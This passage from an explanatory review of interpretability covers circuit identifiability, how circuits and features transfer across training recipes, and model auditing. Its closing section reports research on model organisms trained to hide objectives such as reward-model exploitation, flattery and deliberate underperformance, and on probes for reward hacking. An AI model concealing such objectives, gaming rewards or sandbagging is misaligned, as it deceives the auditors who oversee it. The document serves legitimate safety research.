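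The evidence for different mechanisms among the five seed models is weaker. In four of them, the pair is one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and in the fifth it is one in layer 8 and one in layer 9. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so these could be copies of one mechanism in different positions. At a threshold of 0.95, two of the five models need a third head, but a small shift in success rate is enough to cause that. One model went from needing two heads to needing three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

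Circuit size also doesn't show what the components calculate. A network that needs three hidden units may run the same algorithm as one that needs two, but spread across more units. In the terms used for modular addition, circuit size can be used to detect differences in the circuit or the encoding, but showing a difference in algorithm requires further evidence.

### The cost of being sure

Each intervention either succeeds or fails, so an experimenter has to estimate the success rate from many interventions. If the true rate is near 0.9, the estimate from n interventions is typically off by about 0.3/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many interventions.

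He, Wu and colleagues turn this into a general law for what they call certificates. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, with a chance of at most α of accepting a false one. On average, it needs at least

n = ln(1/α) / D

interventions, where D is the average amount of evidence per intervention against the most similar network for which the claim is false. For the claim that some small set of components has a success rate above τ, D is approximately Δ² / (2τ(1 − τ)), where Δ is the gap between the best set's true success rate and the threshold. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, a gap of 0.01 requires about 5,400 interventions and a gap of 0.001 about 540,000.

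The table compares the exact minimum with the median number that the researchers' certificate needed in simulated tests of the recurrent networks. The last row comes from a different network.

| Gap to the threshold | Theoretical minimum | Median needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.02 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 0.01 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.001 | 538,000 | 2,140,000 |

The language models followed the same pattern. In one seed model, the best pair of heads was 0.075 above the threshold, and confirming that two heads were enough took 391 interventions. In another, the gap was 0.007, and confirming the same claim took 43,756 interventions. Both models have a circuit size of two, so the number of interventions needed can't be inferred from circuit size.

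Researchers usually estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and use those estimates to determine the circuit size. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

The evidence needed also depends on the exact claim. An experimenter can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one such set, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair. This took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions in the larger models the researchers tested.

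Such tests often need a manageable number of interventions. The researchers registered claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, used a pilot study to predict how many interventions each claim would need, and then ran the tests. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. In one family of models, naming a country's capital needed exactly three attention heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three again at 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

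### Different circuits that do the same work

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer different mechanisms from circuits that merely look different. Automated circuit discovery treats a network as a set of components joined by connections, or edges. A typical program removes edges one by one, leaves out those whose removal hardly affects the output, and returns the rest as the circuit. Researchers then compare two circuits by their overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either.

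Overlap between circuits can be low even when the network has not changed. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and the network needs only one of them. The program removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so two runs that test the edges in different orders return different circuits.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this kind of variation in real models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" the right answer is D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia language models, 75 in all. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, almost as much as repeated extractions from the same band, which overlapped by 0.39. The low overlap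 between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the added edges were almost as useful on the other bands. In the four larger models, swapping internal activations between bands also worked practically as well as swapping them within a band.

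Such a negative result means little if the tests could not have found a real difference, so the researchers built a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers in which the first word of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Six models learned both rules and used separate components for them. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all.

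The tests could have missed advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and they did not look for specialization at particular positions in the text. All the circuits in a comparison came from the same trained network, so the study shows how much circuits can vary when the network stays the same. Any difference found between two recipes has to exceed that baseline.

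### Transfer tests and overlap

A transfer test checks whether a circuit found with one set of inputs still works on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran such tests on variants of four tasks in three language models. The variants changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter but kept the same rule. The researchers scored each circuit by its faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. They counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness fell by more than the measurement noise.

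| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap is nearly the same for pairs that transfer both ways and pairs that transfer only one way, because it counts every edge equally, whether or not the network depends on it. A transfer test measures whether the edges perform the task, which is what a claim about mechanism needs to establish.

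One task was to recall what is in a box after reading a list of boxes and their contents. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model evidently needs something for late items that the circuit for early ones lacks.

Of the other 93 pairs, only the seven that fail to transfer in either direction are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Transfer in just one direction would also occur if one variant needed everything the other needs and a little more. All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, which agrees with the results of Makou and colleagues on a very similar task.

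Measuring only faithfulness can also miss a difference in mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and extracted a single circuit for the mixture from Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Among the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A circuit that explains a whole dataset well may therefore combine two mechanisms.

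The method used to find a circuit can matter even more than the inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) extracted circuits from GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John, using thousands of combinations of settings from published tools. The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04, and knowing which cases one circuit handled was almost no help in predicting which cases the other handled. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour was in early layers (41% of the circuits) and that it was in late layers (28%).

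Mahale presents this as evidence against the idea that differing circuits are usually interchangeable. But the two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and checked that their circuits reproduced most of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of a possible 32,491 edges and may have captured different fragments of the computation. Either way, a researcher who uses different analysis settings for two networks cannot attribute the difference between their circuits to training.

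### Does a network have one right explanation?

Underspecification means that many networks fit the same data. A similar problem, non-identifiability, arises when many explanations fit the same network. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. For example, if a linear model uses readings from two thermometers that always agree, the data determine the sum of the weights on the two readings but not each weight.

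In 2025, Méloux and colleagues examined tiny networks trained on logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, several circuits reproduced a network's output without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits in similar networks. Regularizers that favour sparse weights were only weakly associated with having a single circuit, so a developer can't rely on them to remove the ambiguity.

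Language models can have the same problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models riddles that require two facts, such as one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba". Copying the activations of twelve neurons from a simpler question about Simba usually made the intermediate step the model's preferred answer. Yavuz then tested every subset of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where all twelve together changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone, so it would be misleading to call either subset the mechanism.

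Yet some questions about circuits have only one answer. In each of the five seed models that He, Wu and colleagues studied, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads had a success rate above 0.9. How serious the problem is depends on which components a researcher considers and how they define success.

Several replies to the argument propose narrowing the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking causal questions that an experiment can settle. Swapping a given head under stated conditions has one definite effect, but the question of whether the mechanism is in that head has no definite answer if other heads can do the same work. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, calls on researchers to state their assumptions, such as the assumption that swapping activations does not switch on a dormant circuit.

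Sun and Toneva accept non-identifiability as a consequence of comparing networks at a fixed level of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined.

Researchers can often compare two training recipes without settling on the one true explanation of either network. They need only state a property, such as whether two attention heads are enough for the task, and test whether the networks differ in it.

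### An order of tests for two recipes

The cheapest tests should come first, because a clear difference in behaviour can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Train several networks with each recipe, using the same set of random starts for both. Compare their answers case by case as well as their average scores. The spread within each recipe shows how much difference to expect from chance.

2. List the rules that could plausibly solve the task and build inputs on which they disagree. If the two recipes consistently lead to different answers on these inputs, the networks differ in a way that matters for behaviour. If they agree, they may still differ in ways that nobody thought to test.

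3. Compare activations or circuits with identical settings for every network, and repeat the extraction on a single network to see how much the method varies by itself. A difference larger than this variation and the spread between random starts is a reason to look further, but it does not establish a different mechanism.

4. Alter the internals. Find the components that carry the answer separately in each network, because their positions are arbitrary, and apply the same interchange test to all of them. It is safer to copy activations from other inputs than to set them to zero. When Yavuz zeroed twelve neurons in a small model that was naming capitals, its preference for the right answer fell by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons were about equally active for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information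 about a particular capital.

5. Test whether each circuit works on other variants of the task, and compare the pattern of successes and failures between recipes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds a useful control, which is to check that a circuit matters more for its own task than for unrelated ones. A pair of networks with a known difference in mechanism shows whether the tests can detect one.

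A pilot study can show whether the fourth test is feasible. An experimenter needs roughly 1,100 interventions on each network to distinguish success rates of 0.95 and 0.93 at about two standard errors, and about 110,000 if the rates differ by only 0.002. Even a perfectly measured difference between two networks may come from their random starts, since the best pairs in the five seed models ranged from 0.905 to 0.975 under a single recipe. When the difference is that small, training more networks is more useful than measuring the same two more precisely.

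## Do interpretability findings carry over from one training recipe to another?

Running all of these tests on every new network would be slow, so researchers would like to reuse what they learned from an earlier one. How well this works depends on what they try to reuse. Suppose a researcher knows how one language model completes the sentence about Mary and John, and now has a model with a different training recipe. Five things might carry over:

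- A motif, which is a general type of component, such as an attention head that looks at the previous word.
- A named circuit, which is a claim about the heads that do the work in this particular task.
- A feature direction, which is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as "this word is a name".
- A trained tool, which is a small model fitted to the first network's activations in order to read information from them.
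- The method of investigation, which the researcher would have to apply again from the start.

### Motifs

The universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one. Olah and colleagues also considered a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and others do not.

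Induction heads are the best-known evidence that findings can carry over. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head attends to the word after the first "Harry", which makes "Potter" a more likely continuation. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each word to the one before. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and with similar timing during training. Trott suggests that this is because they directly help predict the next word, which is what these models are trained to do.

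In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that they developed similarly in models of different sizes. Trott then examined previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seeds. In nearly all the runs, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Curves of the heads' attention to the previous token during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

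This is good evidence that the motif is robust to changes in random seed and model size. It provides little evidence about other training recipes, because the Pythia models all learned from the same data in much the same way. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models' predictions depended on those heads.

A motif can also look different in another model family. Successor heads help a model continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", and earlier work described them as attending mainly to the current word. Xu (2026) looked for them in three models with about a billion active parameters in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. In two of the models, the strongest candidate head put at least 95% of its attention on the current word. In the third, Pythia 1B, the strongest candidate put 91% on the previous word and 7% on the current one.

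### One task, three circuits

Xu mainly asked whether the circuit for the task with Mary and John carries over between the same three models. The second model, OLMo 1B, has a different architecture from the first and was trained on different text. The third, OLMoE, resembles OLMo but is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small networks in a layer.

All three models gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in at least 99.6% of the prompts. The right name was also the most likely next word in 90.4% of cases for Pythia and 87.8% for OLMo, but only 58.6% for OLMoE, where words such as "the" often scored higher than both names.

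Xu selected four types of head by where they attend: previous-token heads, induction heads, name-mover heads (which attend from the end of the sentence to the right name) and S-inhibition heads (which attend to the repeated name and help rule it out). Xu then removed one type at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, and recorded how often the right name was still the most likely word. The table shows the change in percentage points.

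| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In each model, removing a different type of head does the most harm. In Pythia, the previous-token heads are essential for this task. Removing them doesn't just damage the model in general, since it had no effect on a second task, in which the model had to name a year later than a given one. In OLMo, the S-inhibition heads matter most, and in OLMoE the name-mover heads. As a control, Xu removed random heads from the same layers. In the name-mover comparison, this lowered performance by an average of only 0.5 points in OLMoE but 9.6 points in OLMo, so the evidence that OLMo depends on its name-mover heads is weak.

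Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy but cut the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, so someone measuring only accuracy would have missed the heads' contribution.

In the original analysis of this task, published in 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that name-mover heads matter most in GPT-2 small. Their circuit would therefore have described OLMoE fairly well but Pythia poorly. Xu could not repeat the comparison in GPT-2 small, because in this set-up the model ranked the right name above the other only 57% of the time. This is surprising, since He, Wu and colleagues measured about 99% accuracy for the same model on a similar task. The prompts or the procedure probably differ in some way that affects the result.

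Xu repeated the experiment with three other tasks and concluded that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same leading type of head with a comparable effect. This somewhat overstates the differences, because OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads in a task about which person lives in which city. Removing those heads lowered accuracy by 32 points in OLMo and 38 points in OLMoE.

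The study shows that a named circuit can fail to carry over even when the behaviour does. It cannot show how much of this is due to the training recipe in the narrow sense (optimizer, regularizer and augmentation), because the models also differ in architecture, data and tokenization. Each model also had only one training run, so a different random seed might have changed the leading type of head.

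### The same model before and after retraining

Comparing a model with the one it was retrained from removes some of these differences. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch is slow, so developers often retrain an existing autoregressive model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models with their autoregressive originals, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

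For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. They measured how much the sets from before and after retraining overlapped, and the average layer where the influence lay. Each cell in the table gives the Qwen pair first and the LLaMA pair second.

| Task | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.19, 0.09 | 17.5, 18.2 | 20.4, 19.8 |
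| Naming a later year | 0.29, 0.05 | 18.7, 17.3 | 14.4, 11.7 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.23, 0.02 | 13.7, 13.1 | 3.8, 3.9 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.01, 0.03 | 16.5, 17.1 | 4.8, 5.3 |

The computation stayed in the middle or later layers for the first two tasks, which require only the text before the answer. It moved to the early layers in both families for the last two, which require the model to use the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps old circuits that still suit the task and otherwise reorganizes the computation.

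The change in depth is stronger evidence for this than the overlap is. In the Qwen pair, overlap was higher for filling in a phrase than for the task with Mary and John. The repeated extractions by Makou and colleagues also showed that low overlap is weak evidence by itself. But the shared connections clearly matter. When Kong and colleagues removed the connections that the Qwen pair shared, accuracy on the Mary and John task fell to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% when they removed the same number of unshared connections.

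The retraining changed three things at once (the objective, the data and the way the model produces text), so the experiment does not show which change shifted the computation. It also does not compare a retrained diffusion model with one trained from scratch, which would show whether the shortcut of retraining an existing model produces a different mechanism.

### Feature directions

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of values called the residual stream. A feature direction is a direction in the space of these values. Suppose one network has only two values and stores tense in the first and grammatical number (singular or plural) in the second, so a word has the activations (t, n). Another network might store the same word as (−n, t), the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees. The second network holds the same information, but anyone who reads its first value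 to find the tense gets the number instead.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that networks trained from different random seeds differ mainly by a rotation of their activations. The study used nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters and some much smaller networks that check whether brackets match. McCann ran two networks on the same text and rotated one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, as He, Williams and Harvey did with their image classifiers. The rotations were about as large as random ones. The Pythia models have 512 values in the residual stream, so a rotation unrelated to the original axes should be at a distance of about √(2 · 512) = 32 from no rotation, and the average was 31.99. A direction found in one model therefore doesn't show where to find the matching direction in another unless it is rotated first. When McCann added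 unrotated directions from one Pythia model to the activations of others, for example to push their output towards positive sentiment, the output changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model.

After rotation, many features do seem to correspond, but not all of them. McCann's evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one property. In the simplest case, its score is v · h + b, where h is the list of activations, v is a list of weights, and b is a constant. A probe for tense trained on the first network in the example above would have v = (1, 0) and fail on the second.

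A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what to find. It has two parts:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and training keeps most of its entries at zero. The decoder is trained to rebuild h from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

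Explained variance measures how well the rebuilt activations match the originals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When McCann applied one Pythia model's autoencoder to another, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. After rotation, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

It is easy to score high on this test. In the small networks, rotated activations scored 0.98 to 0.99, but random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A better test is whether the same feature is active on the same words in both networks. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between matching features was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. McCann also predicted how much removing each component of one small network would harm another. The predictions correlated with the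 real effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance. Rotation therefore recovers much of the shared structure, but the roles of individual components carry over only in part.

A more common way to compare autoencoders is to check whether their decoder directions match. By this measure, at least 98% of the features in the middle layers had a counterpart in the other network, even without rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should have turned the directions away from each other. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same weights and stayed close to them.

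Autoencoders also vary when the network stays the same. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. This doesn't show that the other 70% of the model's features are accidental, because the model was the same each time and an autoencoder can divide up the same activations in many ways. Another study the paper cites found that individual features change from seed to seed, but the space they cover together stays much the same, just as two different pairs of axes can describe the same sheet of paper. If autoencoders for two training recipes share 30% of their features, this is therefore no evidence that the recipes produced different models.

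Interpretability tools carry over best between closely related models. Chen and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on a base model worked equally well on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Longer training can change the activations so much that an autoencoder no longer works without adjustment. McCann trained an autoencoder on a Pythia model after 3,000 steps and applied it to the same model after 143,000 steps. Explained variance was −0.86, and rotation raised it to 0.73.

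### A reading method that gives opposite results

Some methods need no separate training but still rely on an assumption about the network. Image transformers divide a picture into patches and usually compute the label from one extra token. Patch decoding also applies the final classification step to each patch, much as the logit lens does with words. For a photo of an elephant, this produces a map of "elephant" scores, which researchers expect to be highest on the animal.

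Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of models by measuring the share of images in which the object's patches scored higher on average than the background. The share was 98.4% for a standard ViT-B/16 classifier. It was 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The second model's map therefore nearly always highlighted the background. Almost all the classifiers in the study were more than 88% accurate, so poor accuracy does not explain the reversal.

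Here, a change of recipe coincides with a complete reversal of what an interpretability method shows. But the public models may also differ in other parts of their recipes, and sharpness-aware minimization is not a choice made for speed, since it needs an extra gradient calculation at each step. Model size can also reverse the map. In DeiT, another family of image transformers, the share was 92.2% for one model and 1.4% for a smaller one. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, changing the random seed was sometimes enough to reverse the map.

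They also prove that the reversal need not affect the network's answers. In a simplified transformer, a single number α controls how the patches contribute to one another and to the extra token. The other weights can compensate for α, so the network gives exactly the same optimal scores for any positive α and for any α of −1 or below. The map highlights the object on average when α is positive, and the background when α is −1 or below. A loss that depends only on the scores has the same minimum in both cases, so the starting weights and the rest of the training recipe determine which map the network learns.

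### Repeating the investigation

Xu concludes that the method carries over even though the circuit does not. For each new model, a researcher should test all the plausible types of head again. This approach gave an interpretable result for every combination of task and model, but some steps needed changing.

In the task about people and cities, Xu first selected heads in Pythia that attend to the right city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Most of these heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, and once Xu excluded heads of that type, the selected heads did support the task. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where the excluded heads were the ones that supported the task. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one by one to check what each contributes.

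If software could carry out such an investigation automatically and with few resources, it would matter less whether findings carry over. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory of generalizability, meaning an account of what makes two models alike, to make sense of the results.

### Telling a recipe effect from chance

Any comparison between recipes also has to allow for differences between runs of the same recipe, such as the differences in circuit size that He, Wu and colleagues found between random seeds. Chen and colleagues show how to do this for fine-tuning. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-1.7B, to call software functions, running each recipe several times with different seeds. One recipe was supervised fine-tuning on example answers; another was DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and a third was GRPO,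 a light form of reinforcement learning.

The comparison uses each model's 10,000 strongest links, where a link is a pair of sparse autoencoder features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that were active together. The distance between two models is 1 minus the overlap of their links.

| Recipe | Distance from the base model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
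| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

The base model and a single GRPO run are about 0.036 apart, but two GRPO runs are just as far from each other, so this distance alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning had a consistent effect. Only supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the model by more than the difference between reruns. GRPO may still have had a consistent effect, because a change shared by all its runs could be hidden in the variation between them.

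The number of runs limits how much such a comparison can prove. If the base model were like any other run, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that every run lies further from the base than any two runs lie from each other would be at most 1/(k + 1). With four runs, this bound is 20%, however large the distance. Reaching 5% takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 with supervised fine-tuning, and all of them met this criterion.

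Comparing two recipes directly takes fewer runs. If the recipes made no difference, the chance that n₁ runs of one and n₂ runs of the other fall into completely separate ranges would be at most

2 · n₁! · n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

With four runs each, this is 1/35, or about 3%. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO passed this test at 29 steps. They also differed in learning rate and dropout, so the result applies to the two recipes as a whole.

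The hardware used for measurement can also change the results. Rebuilding the links on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as a new random seed did, so Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier conclusion about DPO.

Even the clear result for supervised fine-tuning does not show that the model learned a new mechanism. The layer-14 features found only in the fine-tuned model's links affected its output, on average 12 times as much as random features did. If these features belonged to a new mechanism, their effect relative to that of features found only in the base model's links should have been larger in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. In two of three tests, this relative effect was smaller in the fine-tuned model, and the third test was inconclusive.

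### A theory of what generalizes

Trott proposes five ways a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. The two may have the same function, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations. Only a shared function is necessary to call them the same circuit, but each of the other similarities makes the match more convincing.

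This helps explain why the evidence in this section seems to conflict. Previous-token heads are very similar in timing but less similar in position. McCann's networks share the overall arrangement of their activations but not its orientation, and the functions of their components match only partly. Xu's models all have heads with the expected attention patterns, but the same pattern has different effects on the answer.

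Trott's theory is mostly a vocabulary and does not yet predict which findings will carry over to which models. It defines an individual model by its architecture, starting weights and data, and allows for further factors. It does not list the optimizer or the regularizer, although the experiments on modular addition and on Muon suggest that it should.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have run the most direct test, which would be to train a large language model twice, changing only a speed intervention, and compare the circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the broader question, in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations, among the field's open problems. The question is difficult partly because there is no single way to measure similarity.

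Several studies compare models trained with different optimizers, but they describe weights, features or scores, and none identifies the circuit for a task. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon in language models with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. Muon reached a lower loss, and the weaker components of the weight matrices examined kept more of their strength. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that activations are much sparser in language models pretrained with AdamW than in those pretrained with Muon. Ruan and colleagues trained probes on every layer of their models and found that the right answer had a larger lead in the Muon models. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) changes only the optimizer in existing code for pretraining image models, but evaluates the results by performance on later tasks.

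A proper comparison would need at least four runs with each optimizer to reach the 3% significance level. Each pair of runs should use the same starting weights and data order, but the learning rate should be tuned separately for each optimizer. It would be best to compare the models both after the same amount of training text and at the same loss. After the same amount of text, the faster optimizer has usually reached a lower loss, so a difference in circuits might only mean that one model is further along in training. Comparing them at the same loss avoids this problem, but one model will then have trained on more text than the other.

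They could then remove the four types of head in every model, as Xu did, and check whether the leading type depends on the optimizer or varies just as much between seeds. They could also test whether a probe or autoencoder from one AdamW model works better on other AdamW models than on Muon models, after rotating the activations. Eight runs of a large model would be expensive, so small models would be a reasonable start. Zhang, Kim and colleagues have already trained small GPT-2 models with both optimizers.

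## What dependence on the recipe means for auditing a model

An auditor examines a model for harmful or unintended behaviour, often before a company releases it. Auditors can establish some facts about a model without knowing how optimizers affect circuits, which is still an open question. Suppose an auditor with full access to a model finds that switching off two attention heads stops it from refusing dangerous requests. This finding is about that particular model, so experiments with other training recipes could not overturn it.

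The objection is correct for findings of this kind. But auditors usually also want to conclude that a model does not have some harmful behaviour, and that conclusion depends on how often their methods would find the behaviour if it were present. They can't measure this rate on the deployed model because nobody knows which problems it has. They have to estimate it from other models with known problems, and those models were trained with their own recipes.

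Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and let d be the share of such behaviours that the auditor's method finds. If the method never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model has a 20% chance of having the behaviour an audit looks for, and the method finds 90% of such behaviours in models trained like this one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the method finds only 20% of them, the chance is still about 17% after a clean result, though the audit looks the same in both cases.

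### Where evidence from other models enters an audit

Researchers usually estimate an auditing method's success rate with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known behaviour. The estimate applies to a deployed model only if the method works about as well on that model.

Auditors may also reuse tools built for an earlier model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If a developer monitors a model with such a probe and then trains a successor with a different optimizer, the successor may carry the same signal along another direction, as McCann's Pythia models did with their features. The old probe could then miss reward hacking in the new model.

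A developer who cites research on small models to argue that a large one is safe also needs evidence that the large model works the same way. Even Xu's three models of similar size depended on different attention heads for the same task. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

Finally, the model people use may not be the one the auditor examined. After an audit, developers often fine-tune the model or distil it by training a new "student" model on its outputs. Light fine-tuning may change little, since Chen and colleagues could still use a base model's autoencoder on lightly fine-tuned versions. But a student can start from entirely different weights, and an audit of the original model gives no direct evidence about the student's internals.

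### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, one group trains a model organism with a hidden behaviour, and other groups try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a game in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

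These games show that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but they don't provide a general success rate. Marks and colleagues used a single model, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

To test many models, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or expressing doubts about laws that regulate AI. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained each copy not to admit to the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, a method that learns from both good and bad answers. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

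The agent could chat with each model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, but in 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO.

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations, helped with some training recipes but not others. For models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. For models trained with KTO, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than without them.

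The tools made a large difference in some cases. In a model trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, the agent found the hidden behaviour, doubt about AI laws, in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The best tools overall used a second language model to write many varied prompts and did not need access to activations. The most successful one raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but even this advantage largely disappeared for the models trained with conversations and KTO.

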